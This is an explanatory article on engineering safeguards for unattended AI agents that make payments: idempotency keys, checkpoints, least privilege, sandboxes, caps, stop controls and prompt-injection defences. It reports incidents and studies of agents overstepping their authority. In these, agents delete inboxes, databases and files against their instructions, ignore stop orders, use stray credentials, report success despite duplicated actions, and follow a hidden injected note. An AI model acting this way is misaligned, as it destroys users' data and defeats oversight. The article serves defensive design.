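Automatic retries are less reliable than a careful model that checks before resending a request. Many software libraries resend timed-out requests without notifying the program that uses them. When Li added retries of this kind, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicates occurred before the model could check whether the original request had succeeded.

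Looking up past actions can do harm if the records are out of date. The leading models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions when a service offered a lookup, compared with 13% when it didn't. Without a lookup, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases.

The agents' reports were little help in finding duplicates. In 90% of the runs that contained one, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The agents also didn't take more care with actions they couldn't reverse. After an unclear error, they repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible actions in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

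### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and carry it out only once. With a key, the timed-out payment would go as follows:

1. When the invoice arrives, the company's mail system gives it an ID, such as AP-7731. Before the first payment attempt, the harness makes a key from this ID and saves it in a log, along with the request.
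2. The harness sends the request and the key to the bank.
3. If the request arrives, the bank pays and stores the key with the result.
4. After the timeout, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
5. If the bank already has the key, it returns the stored result and pays nothing. Otherwise it pays now.

The harness can repeat step 4 until it gets a reply. A request stuck in a queue is also harmless, because the bank will recognise its key when the request arrives.

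In Li's original set-up, only two of the 11 kinds of action that needed a key could accept one, and Li thinks real services may accept them even less often. When Li let all 11 accept keys and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The models attached keys in 98% of cases without any special software. For these two faults, the service's rules explained far more of the variation in duplicates than the choice of model did, and the choice of harness explained almost none. A company that plans to run payments unattended should therefore find out whether its bank accepts keys before it compares models.

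### When the model rewrites the request

Ordinary software can retry a request by resending an exact copy, but as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's model writes the request again each time, and the new version may differ. For example, the first request might contain "invoice 7731" and the retry "INV-7731, second attempt". If the system calculates the key used to detect duplicates from the wording, the two requests get different keys, and the bank pays both.

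In Li's data, the agent reused the original key in 432 retries of late requests, and none of them caused a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of them caused a duplicate. In two cases the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. The leading models seldom make this mistake, but when they do, the new key doesn't prevent a duplicate.

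The harness should therefore create and keep the key, and replace any key the model supplies. It is safer still for the harness to resend its saved request than to ask the model to write a new one. If the model does have to rewrite the request, a service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe will reject a repeated key when the request's details have changed. An agent that read €1,840 the first time and €184,000 the second would get an error instead of making a payment, and the harness could hold the invoice until the morning.

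The key also has to distinguish separate actions from repeats of the same one. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) calculates keys from the task, the tool and the details of the call, so two identical calls within a task count as one action. If the request contains only the supplier and the amount, two separate €500 bills from the same supplier would wrongly count as one. Using the ID that the mail system assigns to each invoice avoids this, and the model can't change that ID by misreading the invoice. But a bill sent twice gets two IDs, so the company still needs a separate check for repeated invoice numbers.

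Extra protection can make a model less careful. Li tested software that told the model it would check before any identical retry. In runs with late requests, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help 3% of the time, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the software couldn't detect requests in progress either. Li suggests that such software should attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is unknown without saying it will find out.

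### Compensating for a payment

If the bank doesn't accept keys, the retry may pay the supplier a second time. The bank won't delete the transfer, so the company has to offset it. Since the 1980s, database researchers have used a general method for this called a saga, which divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action to offset it.

The company defines these compensating actions before the batch runs. For a payment, the action is a refund request to the supplier, and for a bookkeeping entry, it is a new entry that cancels it. The harness logs each step as it finishes, including the bank's transaction number. If the job can't continue, the harness compensates for the finished steps in the log, starting with the latest. For the duplicate payment, it cancels the second bookkeeping entry and requests a refund of the second transfer, but leaves the first payment alone.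 The two transfers have the same recipient and amount, so the harness needs the transaction numbers to tell them apart.

The refund request can also time out, so it needs its own key. A supplier may take days to answer or may refuse, so the procedure should set a date on which a person takes over. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation as a separate category but did not test them, so there is little evidence on how well agents handle such faults.

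Even a successful refund doesn't restore the earlier state. The company is without the money for several days, and somebody at the supplier has to deal with the mistake. Li counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Compensation deals with effects outside the system. For the agent's own files and working records, the harness can save checkpoints and return to one when something goes wrong.

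*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents working on software return to an earlier point and try again. Before each decision, the system saves the model's input and the files in its working folder. If the agent decides it is stuck, it sees a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one. It chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. The system then restores the files and the input together, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

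Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to meet in full. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had missed. A run failed if the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could rewind. With two other harnesses, the gains were 23 and 16 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from the beginning lowered it from 78.7% to 70.8%.

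One task shows why returning to the right point matters. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue some images, including six deliberately damaged files that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files. An agent without checkpoints tried to recreate them but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. An agent that could only start over got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs, and completed the task with the correct setting.

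Recovery still failed in many cases. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and let the agent try again from the same point. The agent completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it. AgentRewind also depended on the program that reported missed requirements, and the invoice agent has no equivalent at night.

Removing parts of AgentRewind lowered its success rate considerably.

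| What AgentRewind restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and input, with a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Files and input, without the note | 51.2% |
| Input only, with the note | 43.9% |
| Nothing (the agent carries on) | 62.2% |

Restoring only the input was worse than restoring nothing, presumably because the agent then worked from an outdated description of the files.

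### What a restore leaves in place

An agent that makes payments is always in that last position. AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as a request to another company's service. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint just before the payment to the German supplier. The payment request times out, and the harness crashes and restarts from the checkpoint. The agent's records now show an unpaid invoice and no sign of the timeout, so it sends the payment request again, even though the bank may have already carried out the first one.

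Wang and colleagues report that agents restored by current checkpoint systems can repeat actions in this way, including payments, and that these systems often don't record which outside actions have already happened. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit restored checkpoints, cites a user's report titled "Agent calls tools twice after permission approval".

The harness therefore needs a log of outside actions that is kept separate from the checkpoints, so that a restore doesn't roll it back. The harness should write to this log before each request and again after the reply. After a restore, it compares the log with the bank's records and adds the result to the agent's input before the agent does anything else. If the outcome of a payment is still unknown, the harness retries with the key from the log. AgentRewind does part of this by reading the results of earlier actions from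 its records instead of repeating them. But it does this only for actions before the checkpoint, and the actions after it are the ones the agent is likely to repeat.

Permissions raise the same problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, warns that a restart can restore permissions the agent has already used. If a manager approves one payment of €30,000 and the harness then restores an earlier checkpoint, the approval may look unused. The permanent log should therefore also record that the approval has been used. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any way to roll back.

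A checkpoint can also preserve an error. A conventional system can confirm that a saved file is undamaged, but Wang and colleagues note that an undamaged record in an agent's memory can still be false. If an agent invents a note about a phone call to a supplier, for example, every later checkpoint will contain it. The harness should therefore identify where the error began and restore a checkpoint from before that point. Even then, a restore would have been enough in only about a third of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

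### Changes that stop halfway

UndoBench tests recovery on tasks such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer or changing a database. Each trial has two runs under the same conditions, except that one includes a fault. This lets Sah and colleagues distinguish agents that can't do a task from those that can do it but can't recover from the fault.

In Li's main study, two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When the service acted but its reply got lost, the agents recovered in only 46.7% of the trials in which they had passed the normal run. In UndoBench, two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, succeeded in 79% of normal runs but recovered in only 21% when the system retried after an error. This recovery rate is much lower than Li's, probably because UndoBench's retry rule repeats a failed call without checking what happened.

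Adding keys raised the commercial models' recovery rate to only 33%, because just three of the 12 services in the test recognised the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise them, the rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model returned an empty or invalid answer before calling any tool.

Keys did not help when a change stopped halfway. Sah and colleagues tested the commercial models on four tasks in which a fault could occur before, during or after the change.

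| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key, where the service accepts one | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Log of the agent's own requests | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the service, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The 26% comes entirely from one of the four tasks, switching users to a new version of an online service. The agent could see that the new version was already running, so it skipped that part and finished the rest. It never recovered on the other three tasks. In the first, a version-control program had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. In the second, a storage service didn't show partly uploaded files, so the agent uploaded them again. In the third, a database contained a new table that its catalogue didn't list. With only four tasks, the exact percentages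 mean little, but the failures show that an agent needs to be able to see the half-finished state and have a permitted way to repair it.

The invoice company would face this if it sent all 100 payments to the bank in one file and the bank stopped after 50. The company could ask the bank to process either all the payments or none, or it could give each payment its own key and send the whole list again. Li tested a third option, in which the service uses the key to continue an interrupted batch from where it stopped, and duplicates fell from 25% to zero.

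### Copies outside the agent's reach

Keys and compensation can't bring back a deleted file. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

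What an agent can destroy depends on its tools, even if the task sounds easily reversible, as renumbering pages does. Cross also describes a September incident in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. A Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another had obscured where the copy ended. Nobody could have intervened in time, so only access limits set beforehand or a separate copy would have helped.

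A separate copy also has to work when somebody needs it. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere, and the backup failed too. TV4 investigated and found that human error was the cause and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The newspaper Aftonbladet had first reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent deleted the edit (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The raw footage survived, so the editors could remake the series, but the premiere moved to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work (Euronews, 2026, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*).

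Although no agent caused the loss, the invoice company could lose its records in the same way. It should keep the original invoices separate from the agent's working records, because it can rebuild the records from the invoices but not the other way round. It should also restore a backup to another machine from time to time, to confirm that the copy is complete and see how long that takes. It also needs to keep copies for long enough. If a supplier complains about a missing payment after six weeks, a 30-day version history won't show what the agent changed.

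## Enforcing limits outside the model

The invoice company could try to prevent bad payments by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than €10,000 without approval". It could also program the payment software to reject any request above €10,000. On most nights the two would have the same effect, because the agent usually follows its instructions, but if the agent ignored them, only the software limit would still block the payment.

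A model receives an instruction as text, alongside the invoices and the results of earlier steps. All of that text influences the model's next action, so an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but can't rule it out. The harness may drop the instruction from the input, the model may misinterpret it, or other text may outweigh it. The payment software, however, compares two numbers after the model makes its request, and the result doesn't depend on the model's input.

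### An instruction that got lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue, whom Willison (2026) quotes, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens the older parts of the input to make room. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

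A screenshot shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordered it at 6:02 and again at 6:03 to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete her emails, so the size of the loss is unclear.

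Yue's explanation of the cause is also her own inference. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had put the instruction back into the agent's input.

Whatever the cause, the task required only reading. If the agent hadn't had permission to delete email, losing the instruction would have led only to some failed commands. Weeks of successful trials hadn't revealed the problem, presumably because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

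### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep when no software stops them. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

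With the help of several AI models, they turned the cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, healthcare and software development. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. Each also puts some pressure on the agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction, a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or malicious text planted in the material. The simulated environment leaves both permitted and forbidden routes open, so an agent can always finish without overstepping, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

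Zhang and colleagues tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three harnesses at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results, and its verdict on whether the agent had overstepped matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The best combination did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%.

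| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful or not (91 pairs of tasks) | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious text or ordinary pressure (87 pairs of tasks) | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The first two differences could be due to chance. The third is statistically clear, so a company that defends only against attackers would miss much of the problem. The fourth is an association. The simulated user always refused forbidden proposals, but a hurried person might not.

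The tasks came from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The judge counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so it would have missed any others. Runs also ended after 35 turns or about five minutes, and the rate over a whole night could be quite different. More reasoning didn't reliably prevent overstepping, and neither did ability at the task, since completion rates and overstepping were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations.

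### Least privilege

Since the model can't be relied on to stay within its limits, a designer first decides what the agent can access. Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task requires. The invoice agent needs read access and permission to create payments and add entries to the books. It doesn't need to edit purchase orders, create suppliers, change bank details, send email or delete anything.

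These permissions rule out some of the worst outcomes. An agent that can add entries but not alter old ones can't hide a wrong payment, even by accident. If another system maintains the suppliers' bank details, the agent also can't redirect a payment by accepting a forged letter.

However, permissions usually apply to kinds of action and don't distinguish good actions from bad ones of the same kind. An agent with permission to pay the German supplier can pay it €184,000 as easily as €1,840.

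### Credentials the agent can find

Software enforces permissions by checking a credential, such as a password or token, that comes with each request. An agent can therefore do anything allowed by the broadest credential it can find. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, discovered this in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It ran into a login problem and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume.

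The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletion. The agent sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

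Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported. Railway's account agrees with Crane's on how the deletion happened but not on what customers could have done to prevent it. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one project or even one environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

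A token limited to the staging environment would probably have blocked the deletion. This would have met only part of Crane's demand, because Crane also wanted to limit tokens to certain operations, such as changing domains. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. Both sides had a reputation to protect, but neither disputes that the agent had access to a token that could delete the database.

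Railway (2026) has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions of this kind. It also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, gives access only to chosen projects, and has a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent using this connection can't go rogue. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. The fixed set of tools also offers little protection if the agent can run its own commands and finds another token on the disk, as happened in April.

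The invoice company should give the agent separate credentials for the order database, the bank and the books. The bank token could permit payments from one account only, start working at 1:55 a.m. and expire at 6:00, so it would be useless to anyone who stole it at noon. The harness should hold the token and add it to each approved request, so the token never appears in the model's input or in a file the agent can open.

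### An isolated workspace

A sandbox is an isolated workspace that separates the agent's files and programs from everything else on the computer or network. Without one, an agent can delete live project files, as Claude Code did in September 2026. According to the developer's Reddit post, it removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared.

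The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a test environment for software that analyses stock-options data. The fullest account, Antipov's (2026) Russian-language article *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there.

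The script's log listed 55,550 deletions, of which only the 7,332 in the old mirror were intended. The agent didn't tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished. Nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

If the agent's workspace had contained only the mirror, the junctions would have led nowhere. Claude Code includes a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer called WSL2.

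OpenAI found a similar pattern when it investigated a few reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had turned on full access and run OpenAI's coding agent without a sandbox. In these cases, the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the computer's name for the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

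For the invoice agent, the workspace might contain copies of the night's 100 invoices and a read-only extract of open orders. Its network connection could reach only the bank and the accounting system. But these limits don't make the payments safer, because payments have to leave the workspace to be of any use.

### Rules checked before each action

The harness can also check each request before carrying it out. It compares the model's proposed action with fixed rules, written as ordinary code, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Before each of the night's 100 payments, the invoice company's harness might check that

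- the account number matches the one in the supplier file, and nobody has changed it in the past 30 days;
- the amount is at most €10,000 and no more than 2% above the matching order;
- the company hasn't already paid an invoice with this number from this supplier.

The first rule would hold the payments to the three suppliers whose bank details had changed. The second would stop the €184,000 payment, even though that supplier's standing order has no total to compare it with. It would also hold the genuine €30,000 bill until the morning.

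Without such a harness, an agent could still look up the company's policy and apply it, but it may look too late. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents in simulated companies act only when they have authority. In more than 99% of 6,246 runs, the agent read something before it acted, but not necessarily the policy. In 32.8% of the runs where the agent lacked authority, it did harm before it had enough evidence to decide. For Astra and Sol, two OpenAI models that usually read the policy first, the figures were 7.2% and 9.7%.

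Once they had enough evidence, agents in the four strongest configurations decided correctly in 97% to 100% of the cases where they lacked authority. Agents that gather evidence first may also be more careful in other ways, so requiring every agent to gather it might not produce the same accuracy. Even so, the harness could retrieve the relevant policy before each action and add it to the agent's input. Code should still enforce any rule it can express, because a 3% error rate is high for a rule about payments.

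Rules on actions work only if the harness can detect what an action does. In the September incident, a harness that checked commands would have received one request to run a script, and the script then made all 55,550 deletions. The invoice agent's payments are easier to check because each is a separate request with a visible amount and recipient. An agent that can run its own scripts needs isolation as well as rules on its actions.

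### Caps on money, steps and time

A rule that checks payments one at a time can approve a hundred wrong ones, but a cap limits their total. Suppose the company has €2 million in its bank account and pays out about €150,000 on a normal night, and never more than €190,000. The table shows how much money could be wrongly paid out in one night under different limits, assuming the software enforces them correctly.

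| Limits in force | Largest wrong payment | Largest loss in one night |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2 million | €2 million |
| Nightly cap of €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| The same, with at most €10,000 per payment | €10,000 | €200,000 |
| The same, and only to confirmed supplier accounts | €10,000 | €200,000, all of it sent to known suppliers |

The nightly cap alone would let the €184,000 payment through. The limit on each payment stops it, but doesn't reduce the most that could be lost in a night, because 20 wrong payments of €10,000 would still add up to €200,000. Limiting payments to known suppliers doesn't reduce that total either, but a known supplier, unlike a fraudster, will probably return the money.

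These figures limit the loss for one night. If nobody looks at the accounts over a long weekend, three bad nights could cost €600,000, so the company also needs either a weekly cap or a rule that someone must review each batch before the next one starts.

The harness has to count a payment towards the cap before it sends the request. If it waits for the bank's confirmation, the total will leave out requests that have timed out but are still in progress, and the agent could exceed the cap. For the strongest cap, the company could pay suppliers from a separate account without an overdraft and top it up to €200,000 each evening. The bank would then enforce the limit even if the harness had a fault.

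Similar caps can apply to other actions. The agent in the September incident needed to delete 7,332 files. A cap of 8,000 deletions, enforced by the file system, would have stopped the script after about 15 seconds at its average speed. The developer could still have lost up to 8,000 live files, rather than 48,218.

Limits on steps and time mainly control cost and delay. The invoice agent needs five steps per invoice, so a cap of 20 leaves room for rereading a document or checking a status with the bank. A ten-minute deadline for each invoice and a 6:00 a.m. deadline for the batch would keep one bad invoice from delaying the rest.

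A cap on steps doesn't control what the agent does before reaching it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 22% of runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached the 35-step limit, and most of these did not complete the task. In one run, the user asked for a sales target stored in the workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file before the limit stopped it. Least privilege or isolation would have protected the file.

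### Detecting a stalled run

A run can also waste most of its allowance without making progress, like the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply. A stall rule ends such a run before it reaches the cap. To detect a stall, the harness can count the steps since something the task requires last changed.

For the invoice agent, progress could mean that an invoice has moved to a new stage: read, matched, checked, paid or recorded. If six steps pass without the invoice reaching a new stage, or the agent makes the same request with the same result three times, the harness puts that invoice aside and starts the next. The harness shouldn't count the agent's messages or notes as progress, because an agent can keep rewriting its plan indefinitely.

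A bank may take 20 minutes to confirm a transfer, and a rule that treats this wait as a stall could lead the company to abandon a payment that is about to go through. The harness should mark such an invoice as waiting and check with the bank again later. These checks use no model calls, while an agent that keeps checking the status itself could use up its 20 steps in a few minutes.

If ten invoices in a row stall, they probably share a cause, such as an expired token or a change in the bank's software. The harness should then halt the whole batch, since the other 90 would most likely stall too.

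### A stop control that leaves a safe state

The messages Yue sent from her phone became part of the agent's input, as had the earlier instruction that it failed to follow. A stop control should act on the harness or the credentials so that it works whatever the model outputs. The person on call must also be able to reach the stop control without access to the machine that runs the agent.

Stopping at the wrong moment can do damage of its own. If the harness shuts down after the agent has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the next night's batch may pay that invoice again. A safe stop for the invoice agent would have several stages:

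1. The harness refuses any new payment.
2. It waits briefly for the bank's reply to a request already in progress, and otherwise asks for its status.
3. It records the result, or marks the payment as unknown.
4. It cancels the agent's tokens.
5. It sends the person on call a list of the invoices that are paid, unpaid or unknown.

If the harness isn't responding, that person can cancel the token at the bank. This is cruder, because it may leave a payment unrecorded, but it stops further losses. The safe state is fairly easy to define for invoices, since an unpaid bill can wait a day. But an agent halfway through upgrading a hospital's booking system might have to finish or reverse the upgrade before it can safely stop.

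In both deletions, the damage was done before anyone could have used a stop control. The harness therefore has to trigger the stop itself, on conditions the company sets beforehand. These might be three changed bank accounts in one night, a payment in the bank's ledger that is missing from the log, or more than ten held payments. Scheduling payments for nine in the morning would also give a person time to use the stop control.

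### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. An invoice might contain a note, in white text on a white background, that the finance director has approved the bill and the order check is unnecessary. A person wouldn't see the note, but the model would receive it with the rest of the invoice. Developers train models to give some parts of the input more weight than others, but the company's instructions and the supplier's text still reach the model through the same channel. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can therefore write part of the agent's input.

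When a clerk is present, a successful injection still has to produce a step that looks reasonable to someone who knows the suppliers, whereas at night it only has to get past the software. An attacker can also try repeatedly: if a hidden note works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, sending it in 50 invoices gives a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues used matched tasks to compare malicious text with ordinary pressure. When given the malicious text, GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden action in 11.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 did so in 24.9%. The texts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who revises a text after each failure might succeed more often.

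The simplest defence is to put markers around the invoice and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. This may help, but it is another instruction, with the weaknesses of any other. A stronger defence separates the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that can act:

1. A model without any tools reads the invoice and returns only the supplier number, invoice number, order number, date and amount.
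2. Ordinary code checks the format of each field and rejects anything else. A sentence can't pass as an amount.
3. The agent that pays receives these fields and never sees the invoice.
4. The payment software takes the bank account from the supplier file, whatever account number the invoice contains.

The hidden note then cannot reach the paying agent. It could still cause the first model to return a false amount or another supplier's number, so the rules and caps remain necessary. The separation also weakens if the company adds a free-text field, because the text can contain an instruction. The company might need such a field for the supplier's description of the goods, to match the pallets that the warehouse ordered by phone.

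### What tight limits cost

This loss of information is one example of a general objection to tight limits, which is that they reduce the amount of useful work an agent can do. A blocked action may be the only way to finish a task, and an agent that stops at every unfamiliar supplier saves little labour.

The data from Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether limits keep agents from completing tasks. Agents completed the task in about 92% of runs, whether or not they exceeded their authority, so overstepping seems to have gained them almost nothing. But the researchers designed every task so that an agent could finish it within its authority, which isn't guaranteed in real work. The result suggests that limits hardly reduce task completion when they leave a workable route open, but it can't show how often limits in real work leave one.

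Broad limits are more likely to block necessary work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The user's goals require 11 of them, and the other seven go too far. Both groups include actions that spend money, actions that send information and actions that delete something, so a ban on any of these three types would block necessary actions along with excessive ones. Only access to private information could be banned without blocking a necessary action. The researchers chose this mix of actions, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

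A company can estimate how much staff time a payment limit would require. Suppose three of the night's 100 invoices exceed €10,000 and 25 exceed €2,000, and a clerk needs five minutes to review each held payment. A limit of €10,000 per payment takes 15 minutes of the clerk's time every morning. A limit of €2,000 takes just over two hours, but it reduces the largest wrong payment that could go out without review from €10,000 to €2,000. The higher limit is probably the better choice if the agent rarely gets amounts wrong. The company could set a lower limit for suppliers whose invoices the agent often misreads.

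Tight limits also take work to set up, and people under time pressure may skip it. The PocketOS token had more permissions than it needed because that was the easiest kind to create, and many of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened after users turned on full access. People may well be tempted to remove a limit that blocks legitimate work every day. The company can reduce this risk by first testing the rules on past invoices to see which genuine payments they would have held, then adjusting the rule that causes the most unnecessary holds.

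## Deciding when to ask a person

A clerk who earns €24 an hour and spends five minutes reviewing a held payment costs the company €2. The review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than €2 of losses on average. The company can therefore calculate which payments to hold instead of choosing a round threshold such as €10,000.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, q the chance that a reviewer notices the mistake, and c the cost of asking. Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. With one, it loses money only when the reviewer misses the mistake, so the average loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, but the company pays c each time. The review saves the difference, p × q × L, and the company should ask when

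p × q × L > c

With 99.9% accuracy per step, the invoice agent gets about 0.5% of invoices wrong. If the clerk would notice 60% of the wrong payments and the company would lose the full amount of any that went out, a €2 review is worthwhile for payments above €2 / (0.005 × 0.6), or about €667.

That figure shouldn't apply to every payment, because p and L vary. A known supplier will probably return most of an overpayment, so if the company expects to lose only a tenth of it, the threshold rises to about €6,700. If one in 20 payments to newly changed bank accounts goes to a fraudster and none of that money comes back, the threshold for those payments falls to about €67.

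The rule covers only requests to check the agent's work, not requests for consent (as with the €30,000 bill) or for a missing fact (such as the warehouse's phone order).

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a reviewer who never misses a mistake (q = 1), then test how language models make the choice. Eight models predicted the outcomes of real decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and either acted on each prediction or passed it to a person. The prompt stated how often a simple statistical method got such cases right. GPT-5-nano still passed half its cases to a person when the stated accuracy was 91%, while GPT-5-mini passed on half only when the stated accuracy was down to 53%.

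When the models weren't told their accuracy, they had to rely on their own estimates, which were too high in about two-thirds of the conditions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Telling GPT-5-mini how bad a mistake would be and letting it reason more raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%.

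Several of these models are small, and the leading models of late 2026 may be better at judging their own accuracy. The company should still estimate p from its own records of past invoices and let the harness apply the rule. If it leaves the decision to the model, switching models could multiply the number of held payments or nearly eliminate them.

### When there are too many requests

The 60% figure applies to a clerk who looks at each payment properly. If the harness asks about every payment, q might fall to 0.05. Reviewing a €10,000 payment then saves €2.50 on average, barely more than the review costs, and payments under €8,000 aren't worth a five-minute review.

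Suppose the 25 largest invoices make up €120,000 of a normal night's €150,000. Without review, the company would lose an average of €750 a night.

| What the clerk does | Chance of noticing a mistake | Loss prevented per night | Cost of the clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the 25 largest payments for five minutes each | 0.6 | €360 | €50 |
| Reviews all 100 for five minutes each, without really concentrating | 0.05 | €37.50 | €200 |
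| Clicks through all 100 in ten seconds each | 0.05 | €37.50 | €7 |

Asking four times as often prevents about a tenth as much loss. Approving every request without checking it takes little effort, but the company would then have almost no protection, even though someone had signed off on every payment.

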